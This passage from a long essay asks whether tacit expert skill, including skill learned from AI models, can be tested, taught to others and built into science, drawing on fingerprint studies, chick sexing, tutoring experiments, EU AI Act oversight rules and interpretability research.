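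The disagreement matters more when the question is about one case. A patient whose scan led to an operation may want to know what was wrong with her kidney, not how often the nurse is right. The auditor could give her an error rate for cases like hers, but he has to decide which cases those are. Critics of reliabilism, notably Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, call this the generality problem. For example, the same fingerprint decision belongs to the set of all fingerprint comparisons, the set made by this examiner and the set involving galvanised metal, and each set has its own error rate. An examiner's stated reasons help to show which rate is relevant. Without them, the auditor has to guess which features of the case matter to her, so BonJour's demand for reasons still has a practical purpose after a successful test.

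### When to expect good intuition

Tests take time and money, so it is useful to know where a tacit skill is likely to pass them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed an answer in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions seemed to serve them well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both thought intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and when the person has had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses who sense that a premature baby is developing an infection can meet these conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also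 warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure when the conditions are absent.

The teaching experiments with photographs mostly provided such feedback, using a sound or a highlighted picture to show learners at once whether they were right. People often don't get this feedback at work. Fingerprint examiners, for example, rarely find out the true source of a print. In the 2011 study, 65% of examiners said they were not aware of ever having wrongly ruled out a match since their training, but 85% of all the examiners wrongly ruled out at least one during the test. Length of experience was not significantly related to accuracy, as we would expect if casework teaches examiners little about their mistakes.

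A lack of regularity is also a problem for anyone who learns to recognise an AI model's errors. The biology of the retina stays the same from year to year, but a developer can replace a model overnight, and the new version may fail in different ways. The checker's intuition would then be out of date, though she might feel just as sure of it.

An auditor can use these conditions to work out where to expect skill, but still needs the test, because someone can practise with good feedback in regular surroundings and learn very little.

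### Why auditors have to test again

Passing a test shows how a person performed that day. When 75 of the fingerprint examiners judged some of the same pairs again about seven months later, they repeated 85% to 90% of their definite conclusions, according to PCAST. They also repeated roughly 30% of their wrong exclusions. So some errors come from a stable way of seeing a print and others are lapses, and an auditor can't tell which are which from one test.

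A skill may also fade when a machine does the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The tool points out polyps, small growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous type of polyp, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4% (145 of 648) after.

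This is what we would expect if doctors had come to depend on the tool, but the study doesn't prove that they had. Researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so something else may have changed. Critics noted that the centres carried out many more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the tool was off, which would be just as bad for those patients but easier to reverse. Detection rates also depend on who comes to the clinic, and nobody knows how many growths the doctors missed.

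Even if the fall was real, an auditor would struggle to notice it in one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, the auditor would need about 800 examinations by that doctor before the change and another 800 after it. Regular tests on pictures with known answers would be much quicker, because every picture could contain a growth.

People may try harder when they know they are being tested, so the best retests are hidden in ordinary work. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes a laboratory where a quality-control team hid test prints in fingerprint examiners' ordinary work. The examiners made no false matches, and they missed the right candidate only twice when the database search returned it. But they found no match for 41% of the test prints, although the right prints were in the database. In nearly all of these cases, the search had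 apparently failed to return the right candidate. A test limited to comparing pairs of prints would not have revealed this weakness. Similarly, someone who checks an AI model can be excellent at judging the cases she sees and still miss errors in those that never reach her.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14 requires the companies that provide such a system to design it so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard its output or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

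Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and left the oversight requirements unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, also projects that the law will take full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are largely cosmetic and only buy legislators time.

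Articles 14 and 26 don't require an overseer to explain how she recognises an error, so a well-tested tacit skill could count towards her competence. She would also need to be told facts about the system to understand its limits. The bigger problem is that the law sets no standard for the test. Vicente and Matute (2026) point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that the law doesn't define what competencies overseers need. An employer could therefore appoint someone who has completed a course without measuring how many of the system's errors she catches.

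Article 14 comes closest to the practice of fingerprint laboratories in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The fingerprint studies suggest this will work best if neither person knows what the other has concluded.

However, Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If an overseer let the output stand because it looked right to her, her test scores would show that her impressions are usually accurate, but an applicant could not learn from them what had counted against the application.

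## Can the skill be passed on to other people?

Even a skill that does well in tests is lost when the person who has it leaves, unless other people can learn it. If she can't explain it, they have to learn by watching her or by practising on the kind of cases she learned from.

### Building the TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build one spread. He interviewed members of the seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in the summer of 1971, and later visited five in North America. Success was easy to recognise in this case because a laser either works or doesn't.

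Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or taken on someone from there. Even after a visit, attempts often failed, and more visits and calls followed.

Some of this came from scientists holding back details that they could have written down, not from tacit knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

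But the successful laboratories didn't know which details mattered either. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins returns to the leads that had to be short. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal framework to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. The visitor and her host could both get this right without knowing that the length mattered.

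People who learn this way can also pick up requirements that don't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thinks that better contact between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

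Collins's evidence comes from interviews with a few laboratories, so it can't show that written instructions were bound to fail. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to follow it, and had begun by phoning its authors to check the measurements. Personal contact probably matters most while nobody knows what to write down. Similarly, Western groups measuring how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing could not match a result from Moscow until physicists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other.

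A learner who gets no explanation therefore needs something to copy, feedback on her attempts, and a test that shows when she has succeeded. The laser builders needed access to a working device or to someone who had built one. When the skill is judging images, labelled examples can replace that person, as the mammograms did for Hegdé's subjects. This should make visual skills easier to pass on than laser building, as long as somebody knows the correct labels.

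### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, about a month before the males grow combs. The people who do this are a popular example of experts who cannot explain their skill. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

A chick sexer gently squeezes open the vent under the bird's tail to expose a bead about the size of a pinhead, and looks at it for about half a second. Trainees practised on live birds and experts checked their answers. If professionals disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to determine its sex. Five professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, about 99.4%.

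Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between the sexes in a published set of 18 labelled pictures. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of this difference, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

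Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on a sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested it on people with no experience of chick sexing. These novices judged the 18 pictures twice without being told the answers, and half of them read the sheet in between. The professionals judged the pictures once.

| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
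| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | not tested again |

The novices who had only a second look did not improve, so most of the gain must have come from the instructions. The instructions also made the novices' answers more like the professionals'. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that both groups found exactly the same pictures hard.

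The experiment doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The pictures came from articles illustrating rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how common each type is, the novices scored 89.8% and the professionals 84.1%, both still far below what professionals achieve at work. The professionals had never seen such pictures, and couldn't vary the pressure on the chick to see the bead more clearly. In one picture, the angle made a hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so the novices' score may be higher than it would be on new ones.

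Even 89.8% would be far too low for a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. A sexer with 89.8% accuracy would lose about $2.67 on every 100 birds, while one with 99.4% accuracy would earn 78 cents. The novices would also have had to learn to handle the chicks.

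The professionals spent much of their extra practice learning rare types for which the simple rule is little help. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types could speed up the learning, because trainees would no longer have to wait for such birds to turn up.

Even if the people who have a skill cannot describe it, somebody else may be able to. Chick sexing was also less tacit than its reputation suggests. The sexers knew they were looking at the bead, and some already called males "round" and females "pointy", but none remembered being shown a simple diagram of the difference during training.

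### Verbal overshadowing

Putting a skill into words might also damage it. The best-known evidence is a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler in which people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing.

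Later studies suggested that the effect was much smaller, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories. People who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4% less likely to pick him out than people who had not described him. Those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16% less likely. These results confirm the effect but show that it depends heavily on timing. The delayed description also came closer to the lineup, so the harm may be partly temporary.

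Describing a robber may also make a witness more reluctant to pick anyone from a lineup, without making their memory of his face worse. To distinguish this reluctance from worse memory, researchers need lineups that don't include the robber, so they can measure how often witnesses pick an innocent person (the false-alarm rate).

It is unclear how much of this applies to a trained skill. The witnesses saw one face in one video, whereas Hegdé's subjects practised on more than a thousand mammograms with feedback. Verbal overshadowing also affects the person who gives the description, so it isn't evidence that descriptions harm the people who learn from them. The novices who read about the chicks' beads benefited. A sensible precaution is to measure a holder's skill before and after she describes it.

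### Machine-written accounts of expert skill

If experts describe their own skill badly, a language model may be able to describe it by studying what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 conversations that each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to write down the steps experts follow to decide what to say. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with four expert tutors.

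They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave most of them one of the guides, and asked each to reply to five new mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were. The table shows how far the average novice scored below experts who had replied to the same mistakes.

| Guidance | Novices | Points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
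| Guide based on interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, with no limit on steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices using the last guide scored about as well as experts and 0.52 points higher than novices using the interview-based guide. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell.

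That conclusion goes too far, because the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the same conversations into three steps. The format of the interview-based guide may also have been a disadvantage. Novices using it had to choose from ten strategies and ten intentions, while GPT-4o's unlimited guide gave eight steps, one of which was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of the replies from novices with GPT-4o's guide opened with praise such as "Great job" or "Good try". Compared with the interview-based guide, GPT-4o's guide clearly improved scores for caring but not for usefulness, and an expert could easily have told novices to praise the pupil first.

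The scores are also a weak measure of good teaching. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, their rankings had a correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's overall, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. If reading a short guide is enough to match experts' scores, the scores may not capture much of what experts know.

Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write replies itself using different guides. Its replies scored about the same overall with general tips from a college's tutoring website as with the guide from conversations, but they scored higher on usefulness with the conversation guide. That higher usefulness score is the best sign that GPT-4o found something specific to maths tutoring in the conversations. However, a guide can be helpful without describing how experts decide. Researchers could test whether this guide does so by checking if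 people who read it get better at predicting what experts will say about new mistakes.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimate how much of a judgment people could put into words at all. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers won prizes, which news stories reached a homepage and which jokes got votes. For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting these judgments:

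- computer programs that check features of the text, such as its length
- the same kind of programs together with written criteria that a language model applies, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives
- a model trained directly on the texts and judgments, with the criteria scores as extra information.

When the third method predicts better than the second, Spangher and colleagues call the difference the articulability gap. Programs and written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These are overall figures, but the gap reached 26% for some maths tasks and 28% for some software tasks. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

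Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, since part of it could come from criteria their search missed. They estimate the value of those undiscovered criteria from how often the search was still finding new ones when it stopped. The estimate assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up early, with some allowance for exceptions. Chick sexing is a good reason to be cautious about that assumption, because the shape of the bead was the most valuable clue in those pictures and Biederman missed it for almost 20 years.

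The method also counts a criterion as articulable if a language model can apply it, though a person might find the same criterion harder or easier to use. Researchers could make a similar comparison for a skill with photographs of eyes by giving some people the best written description and others practice with feedback. Any advantage for the second group would measure what the description leaves out.

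### New words for a model's concepts

Sometimes a skill may be hard to pass on because no suitable word exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for the concepts that models use. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, so a familiar word can mislead. If researchers call something inside a model "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them that it probably doesn't, and they could still use it in a sentence with ordinary words.

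A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word for a concept to the vocabulary and adjust only its embedding, using examples of replies that fit the concept and replies that don't. In one experiment, they trained a word on replies that Gemma, a Google model, had scored as good or bad. Gemma scored its own replies 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones.

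Gemma could therefore use the word, but people would still have to learn what it meant. In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain its new words in ordinary English. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the new word in a request. On average across seven simple concepts, the new words moved Gemma's replies 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples, and the explanations moved them 83% of the way.

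An explanation that works on a model may still be useless to a person. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini, another Google model, also gave much shorter replies. But a person told that the new word meant "lack" probably wouldn't guess that it had to do with length. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

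Neither group tested whether people could learn a model's concept from a new word. The closest evidence comes from *Language is not Just for Talking* (Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, 2007), where people had to learn which imaginary aliens to approach or avoid. After each choice, everyone was told whether it was right, and some people were then also given a nonsense name for that kind of alien. Those people learned the categories more easily, although the name gave them no extra information.

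This result has not held up well. In an online replication of one of the experiments, people did not learn faster with names. Another study found that names helped during training but gave only a slight, uncertain advantage in a later test without them. People do seem to learn categories faster when their defining features are easy to name, but a model's unfamiliar concepts may lack such features.

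Chess would be a good place to test the proposal. Researchers could repeat Schut and colleagues' lesson, giving some players a made-up name for each concept and others the same puzzles in the same groups without names. If the players who got names did better on new puzzles, the names would have helped even though nobody could define them.

### What repeated copying loses

When people learn a skill from one another, small losses can add up. Suppose the first holder picks the right eye from a pair 80% of the time, which is 30 percentage points better than guessing. She teaches a group of learners, they teach the next group, and so on. If each generation keeps 90% of the previous one's advantage over chance, the score after n generations is

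50% + 30% × 0.9ⁿ

The alternative is to keep the original examples and teach every generation from them. If this method also passes on 90% of the first holder's advantage, the 10% loss happens only once.

| Generation of learners | Taught by the previous generation | Taught from the stored examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 77.0% |
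| 5 | 67.7% | 77.0% |

After five generations of copying, 59% of the original advantage remains, and after ten only 35%.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, measured what happens to a machine's strategy when people copy it from one another. Players made ten moves through a network of points, gaining or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards, but people tend to avoid losses. In 15 human-only populations, only one of the 600 participants discovered it. Another 15 populations began with five people and three programs that had learned the strategy through extensive practice. Four generations of eight people followed, and each person watched and copied the recorded moves of a player from the previous generation.

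The strategy survived in every generation in nine of the 15 populations that had started with programs, and died out in the other six. In the first generation of learners, people in these 15 populations scored on average about 405 points more than those in the all-human ones. By the fourth generation, the difference was 229 points. After three further rounds of copying, 57% of the original advantage remained, equivalent to each generation keeping about 83%. Both figures are uncertain, and the difference narrowed partly because one all-human population had found the strategy by then. The worked example's smooth decline is too simple, since some populations kept the strategy while others lost it completely.

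The conditions favoured copying, because learners could see the available players' scores and 87% chose the best player. In computer simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, good strategies failed to spread or survive when learners were bad at recognising who was successful. A skill that is hard to test may therefore disappear even if it is easy to copy.

The strategy was also only partly tacit. In each generation of players after the programs, about 30% to 50% mentioned it when asked to write down how they played. The researchers did not show these notes to later players, so the strategy spread by demonstration alone. A one-sentence explanation might have preserved the strategy in some of the populations that lost it.

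Choosing good teachers can make up for copying loss. In the worked example, the first learners average 77%, but some will score higher. If the only ones who teach are those who average 80%, the next generation will also average 77%. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) builds an economic model around this kind of selection. Ide assumes, without measuring it, that there is no copying loss, so novices who learn tacit skills by working beside an expert end up exactly as skilled as she is. Only the more skilled experts take on novices, and each trains several, so average skill rises. But if machines take over junior tasks, the best experts may need fewer novices. The other novices then learn from weaker experts, and good practice spreads more slowly even if the total number of junior jobs stays the same.

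A stored set of examples avoids dependence on a chain of teachers, but somebody has to maintain it. Teachers need to hold some examples back for tests and add new ones when cameras or patients change. They also need to keep taking the answers from patients' records, because if each generation relabelled the photographs using its own judgment, the next would learn its mistakes, and both the stored set and the skill would deteriorate.

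## Can scientists build on it, and does it replace the model?

A skill can outlast the person who first had it if there are good teachers and a stored set of examples. But scientists also want to use a discovery in work that its discoverer never had in mind.

### What later work needs

Delavari and colleagues' claim that the blood vessels in men's eyes have more branches than those in women's is an ordinary scientific finding. Other researchers can count the branches with software and combine the finding with what they know about blood pressure or hormones. They can also use it to predict new cases. For instance, if hormones cause the difference, it should be small in young children. And they can find evidence against it, as happened with the claim about larger optic discs.

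Suppose the study had produced only a woman who picks the man's eye from a pair 75% of the time and can't say how. Other researchers could measure her accuracy, and might find her unreliable, but they couldn't measure the feature she responds to. She has no theory of how men's and women's eyes differ, so they would have nothing to refute and no way to work out what she should see in children's eyes before showing her some.

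Her judgments are still data that scientists can combine with other data. They could show her retinal photographs of the same people before and after hormone treatment, in random order, and see whether her answers shift. If they do, the researchers have learned that something visible in the retina changes with hormones, even if they don't know what it is.

### Trained observers as an instrument

Science has long used people in this way. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe how nineteenth-century makers of scientific atlases tried to keep human judgement out of their pictures, and how many of their twentieth-century successors gave up the attempt. Atlases of X-rays, brain waves and starlight instead taught readers to judge by eye. Astronomers classified a star by comparing its spectrum (its light spread out by wavelength) with those of standard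 stars. The classes follow the stars' temperature and brightness, so other astronomers could build on them even if the person sorting them couldn't list every cue.

An instrument can be useful before anyone can explain what it measures. People used thermometers long before physicists had a good theory of heat. Similarly, a group of trained observers could serve as an instrument for something nobody can yet describe, provided their judgments agree with one another and with an independent fact.

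Raw agreement is a poor measure because two people who are guessing will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which two observers agree, and pₑ is the proportion we would expect if each gave the same mix of answers at random. Suppose two observers sort 100 photographs:

| | Second says "male" | Second says "female" |
|---|---|---|
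| First says "male" | 45 | 15 |
| First says "female" | 5 | 35 |

They agree on 80 photographs, so pₒ is 0.80. The first says "male" 60% of the time and the second 50%, so pₑ is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If two people each flag five of 100 scans and overlap on only one, they agree on 92. But they would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16.

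A high kappa doesn't show that the observers are right, since two people who both judge by the lighting could agree perfectly. The people Delavari and colleagues taught got about 66% of pairs right. If their mistakes were unrelated, any two of them would agree on just 55% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.10. If they agreed much more often than that, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and pooling their answers would not remove those.

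The group's standards also have to stay the same over time. Astronomers could always go back to the standard stars, and a stored set of examples could serve the same purpose for observers who learned from a model.

### Is it understanding?

Someone who accepts all this could still object that science aims for more than good instruments. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would gladly use it, but they would also want to understand how the predictions come about. The philosopher Carl Hempel dismissed this wish as merely psychological. Krenn and colleagues reply with an account by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that makes understanding testable.

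On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, someone who knows that a gas is made of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder.

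The account gives skill a larger part than one might expect. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) summarises de Regt as saying that the model scientists use to represent a theory may vary with their skills. A physicist's feel for gases may well be partly tacit, but it is a feel for the consequences of a theory that others can read. The woman with the photographs has a feel for eyes but no such theory. A chess grandmaster comes closer to understanding, because the rules of chess are explicit and a grandmaster can often say what would change if a pawn were on another square.

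The understanding De Regt asks for has practical value, because a remedy that nobody understands can fail without warning. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give the example of scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave sailors a daily ration. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Once chemists had identified vitamin C, they could explain these failures and make the vitamin cheaply. A tacit skill can likewise stop working without anyone being able to explain why.

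The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's obscurity. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although no counter needs a majority of its own kind to stay put. It makes no difference whether the model is run on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. But until researchers had evidence that such preferences influence where people live, the model showed only how segregation could arise.

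We may not need to look inside a trained observer's head either, as long as tests link her judgments to the truth. But her tacit skill doesn't give researchers a possible cause to look for, as Schelling's model does for real cities. Tests of her skill can show that men's and women's eyes differ visibly, but not how they differ. Boge and Mosig raise a similar doubt about AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Much evidence links it to real proteins, and it has improved scientists' knowledge of which shapes exist, but it doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do.

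Oversight is another reason to want understanding. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that somebody who understands the science has to check AI systems until people can independently confirm that the systems are reliable. In the paper's account, understanding includes being able to challenge a claim and explain its assumptions and limits. A person with a tacit skill can challenge a model's answer but can't do much to explain its assumptions and limits.

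### From a hint to a tested claim

Scientists can build on an unexplained skill before they have a finished theory. They can turn a hint from a model, or from someone's trained eye, into a testable claim, as Delavari and colleagues did with their altered pictures of retinas. The best-known example in mathematics is *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021).

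One of their projects was about knots, which mathematicians define as closed loops in space and describe with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and the researchers suspected a connection between the two kinds that nobody had found. They trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from about a dozen geometric ones, and it was accurate enough to show that a connection existed. According to *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021), a critical review of the work, they used 2.7 million knots and the network was right 78% of the time.

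Davies and colleagues then calculated how sensitive the network's output was to each input. Three numbers stood out, and a network that received only those three did almost as well. They describe the shape of the space close to the knot: a length λ and the two parts of a complex number μ. The mathematicians saw that they could combine them into one quantity with a geometric meaning, which they named the natural slope:

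slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part. If λ is 10 and μ is 0.5 + i, then λ/μ is 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. The signature is roughly half the slope, so here it should be about 2.

They first conjectured that twice the signature never differs from the slope by more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Large sets of data supported this, but they managed to construct knots that broke the rule. They then proved a revised version:

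|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj (the injectivity radius) roughly measures how narrow that space gets. Anyone with the training can calculate both sides, use the theorem in another proof, or look for a mistake in its own proof.

Davis thinks ordinary statistics would probably have found the three numbers too. He is more impressed by the second project, on graphs with up to hundreds of thousands of points. The network gave most weight to a type of connection that the mathematicians had not expected to matter, and this led them to a way of splitting the graphs and to another theorem. But he objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition" in both cases, because the mathematicians learned from the networks only which features seemed important.

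That objection is relevant to tacit skill. In the knot project, the mathematicians got from the network a list of three inputs, which is explicit knowledge, although the paper's title suggests that they gained some of the network's intuition. They already had the skill to recognise what to do with the list.

Outside mathematics, scientists cannot use a proof to check a pattern found inside a model, and the pattern may not correspond to anything in nature. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose models predicted planetary orbits accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore treats a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses that scientists must test with independent evidence.

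A medical example comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model that helps detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into simpler features. Nine features accounted for most of the model's success at detecting the disease, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to chemical marks on the DNA, not fragment length.

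The researchers then built a simple classifier without the large model, using 11 measurements of fragment length that they had selected from 2,478 candidates. On 25 people from a separate study, it reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a classifier that used the chemical marks. With so few people, both figures are very uncertain (the 95% intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79). Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. This is weak medical evidence, but any laboratory can test the idea by measuring fragment lengths in a larger group.

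Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied the same technique on a much larger scale, to models of abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory tests from 41,628 patients. They compared 4,285 features with 141 later diagnoses. After a strict correction for the roughly 600,000 comparisons, 397 features predicted at least one diagnosis. Of the 4,463 associations they found, 69% held up in patients they had set aside and 74% at a second site, but only 27% remained in the original patients after they adjusted for age, smoking and other possible explanations.

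One feature of the scans, called I76, predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Radiologists' reports did not consistently mention anything that matched it. When trained reviewers looked at the scans themselves, they saw badly swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid. They had turned a number inside a model into a sign that other doctors can look for. Earlier research had connected blocked bowels with infection.

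Another feature, I87, has no such description yet. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of those associations remained after the adjustment. It tends to be stronger in people who have had their gallbladder removed and in those with certain liver problems, but neither fully accounts for it. Holland and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a sign of disease that nobody had recognised. But the associations could also arise because everyone in the study had a reason to need an abdominal scan, and hospital codes sometimes record an existing illness late.

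I87 is in some ways the reverse of a tacit human skill. Software can measure it the same way in any hospital, so researchers can already combine it with other measurements and test its predictions. But nobody can say what I87 is, and without a description researchers can't ask what causes it.

### When is the tacit route needed?

None of these findings required people to acquire a skill they couldn't explain. Mathematics now has even less need for such a skill, because models themselves produce the statements and proofs of major results. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion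 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that another result found with AI is extremely quick to verify. Mathematicians may have to work hard to understand why such results are true, but they already have the statements and proofs.

Some knowledge from biological models is also explicit. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting a compact, reusable algorithm for blood cell development from a model trained on single-cell data. Other researchers could run such an algorithm without developing any intuition about cells.

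Learning tacit skill from models has more to offer in perception and strategic judgement. A chess player can't consult an engine during a tournament, and no list of rules would let her decide in time which pawn to push. A doctor may notice that a medical image looks wrong long before she could measure anything in it.

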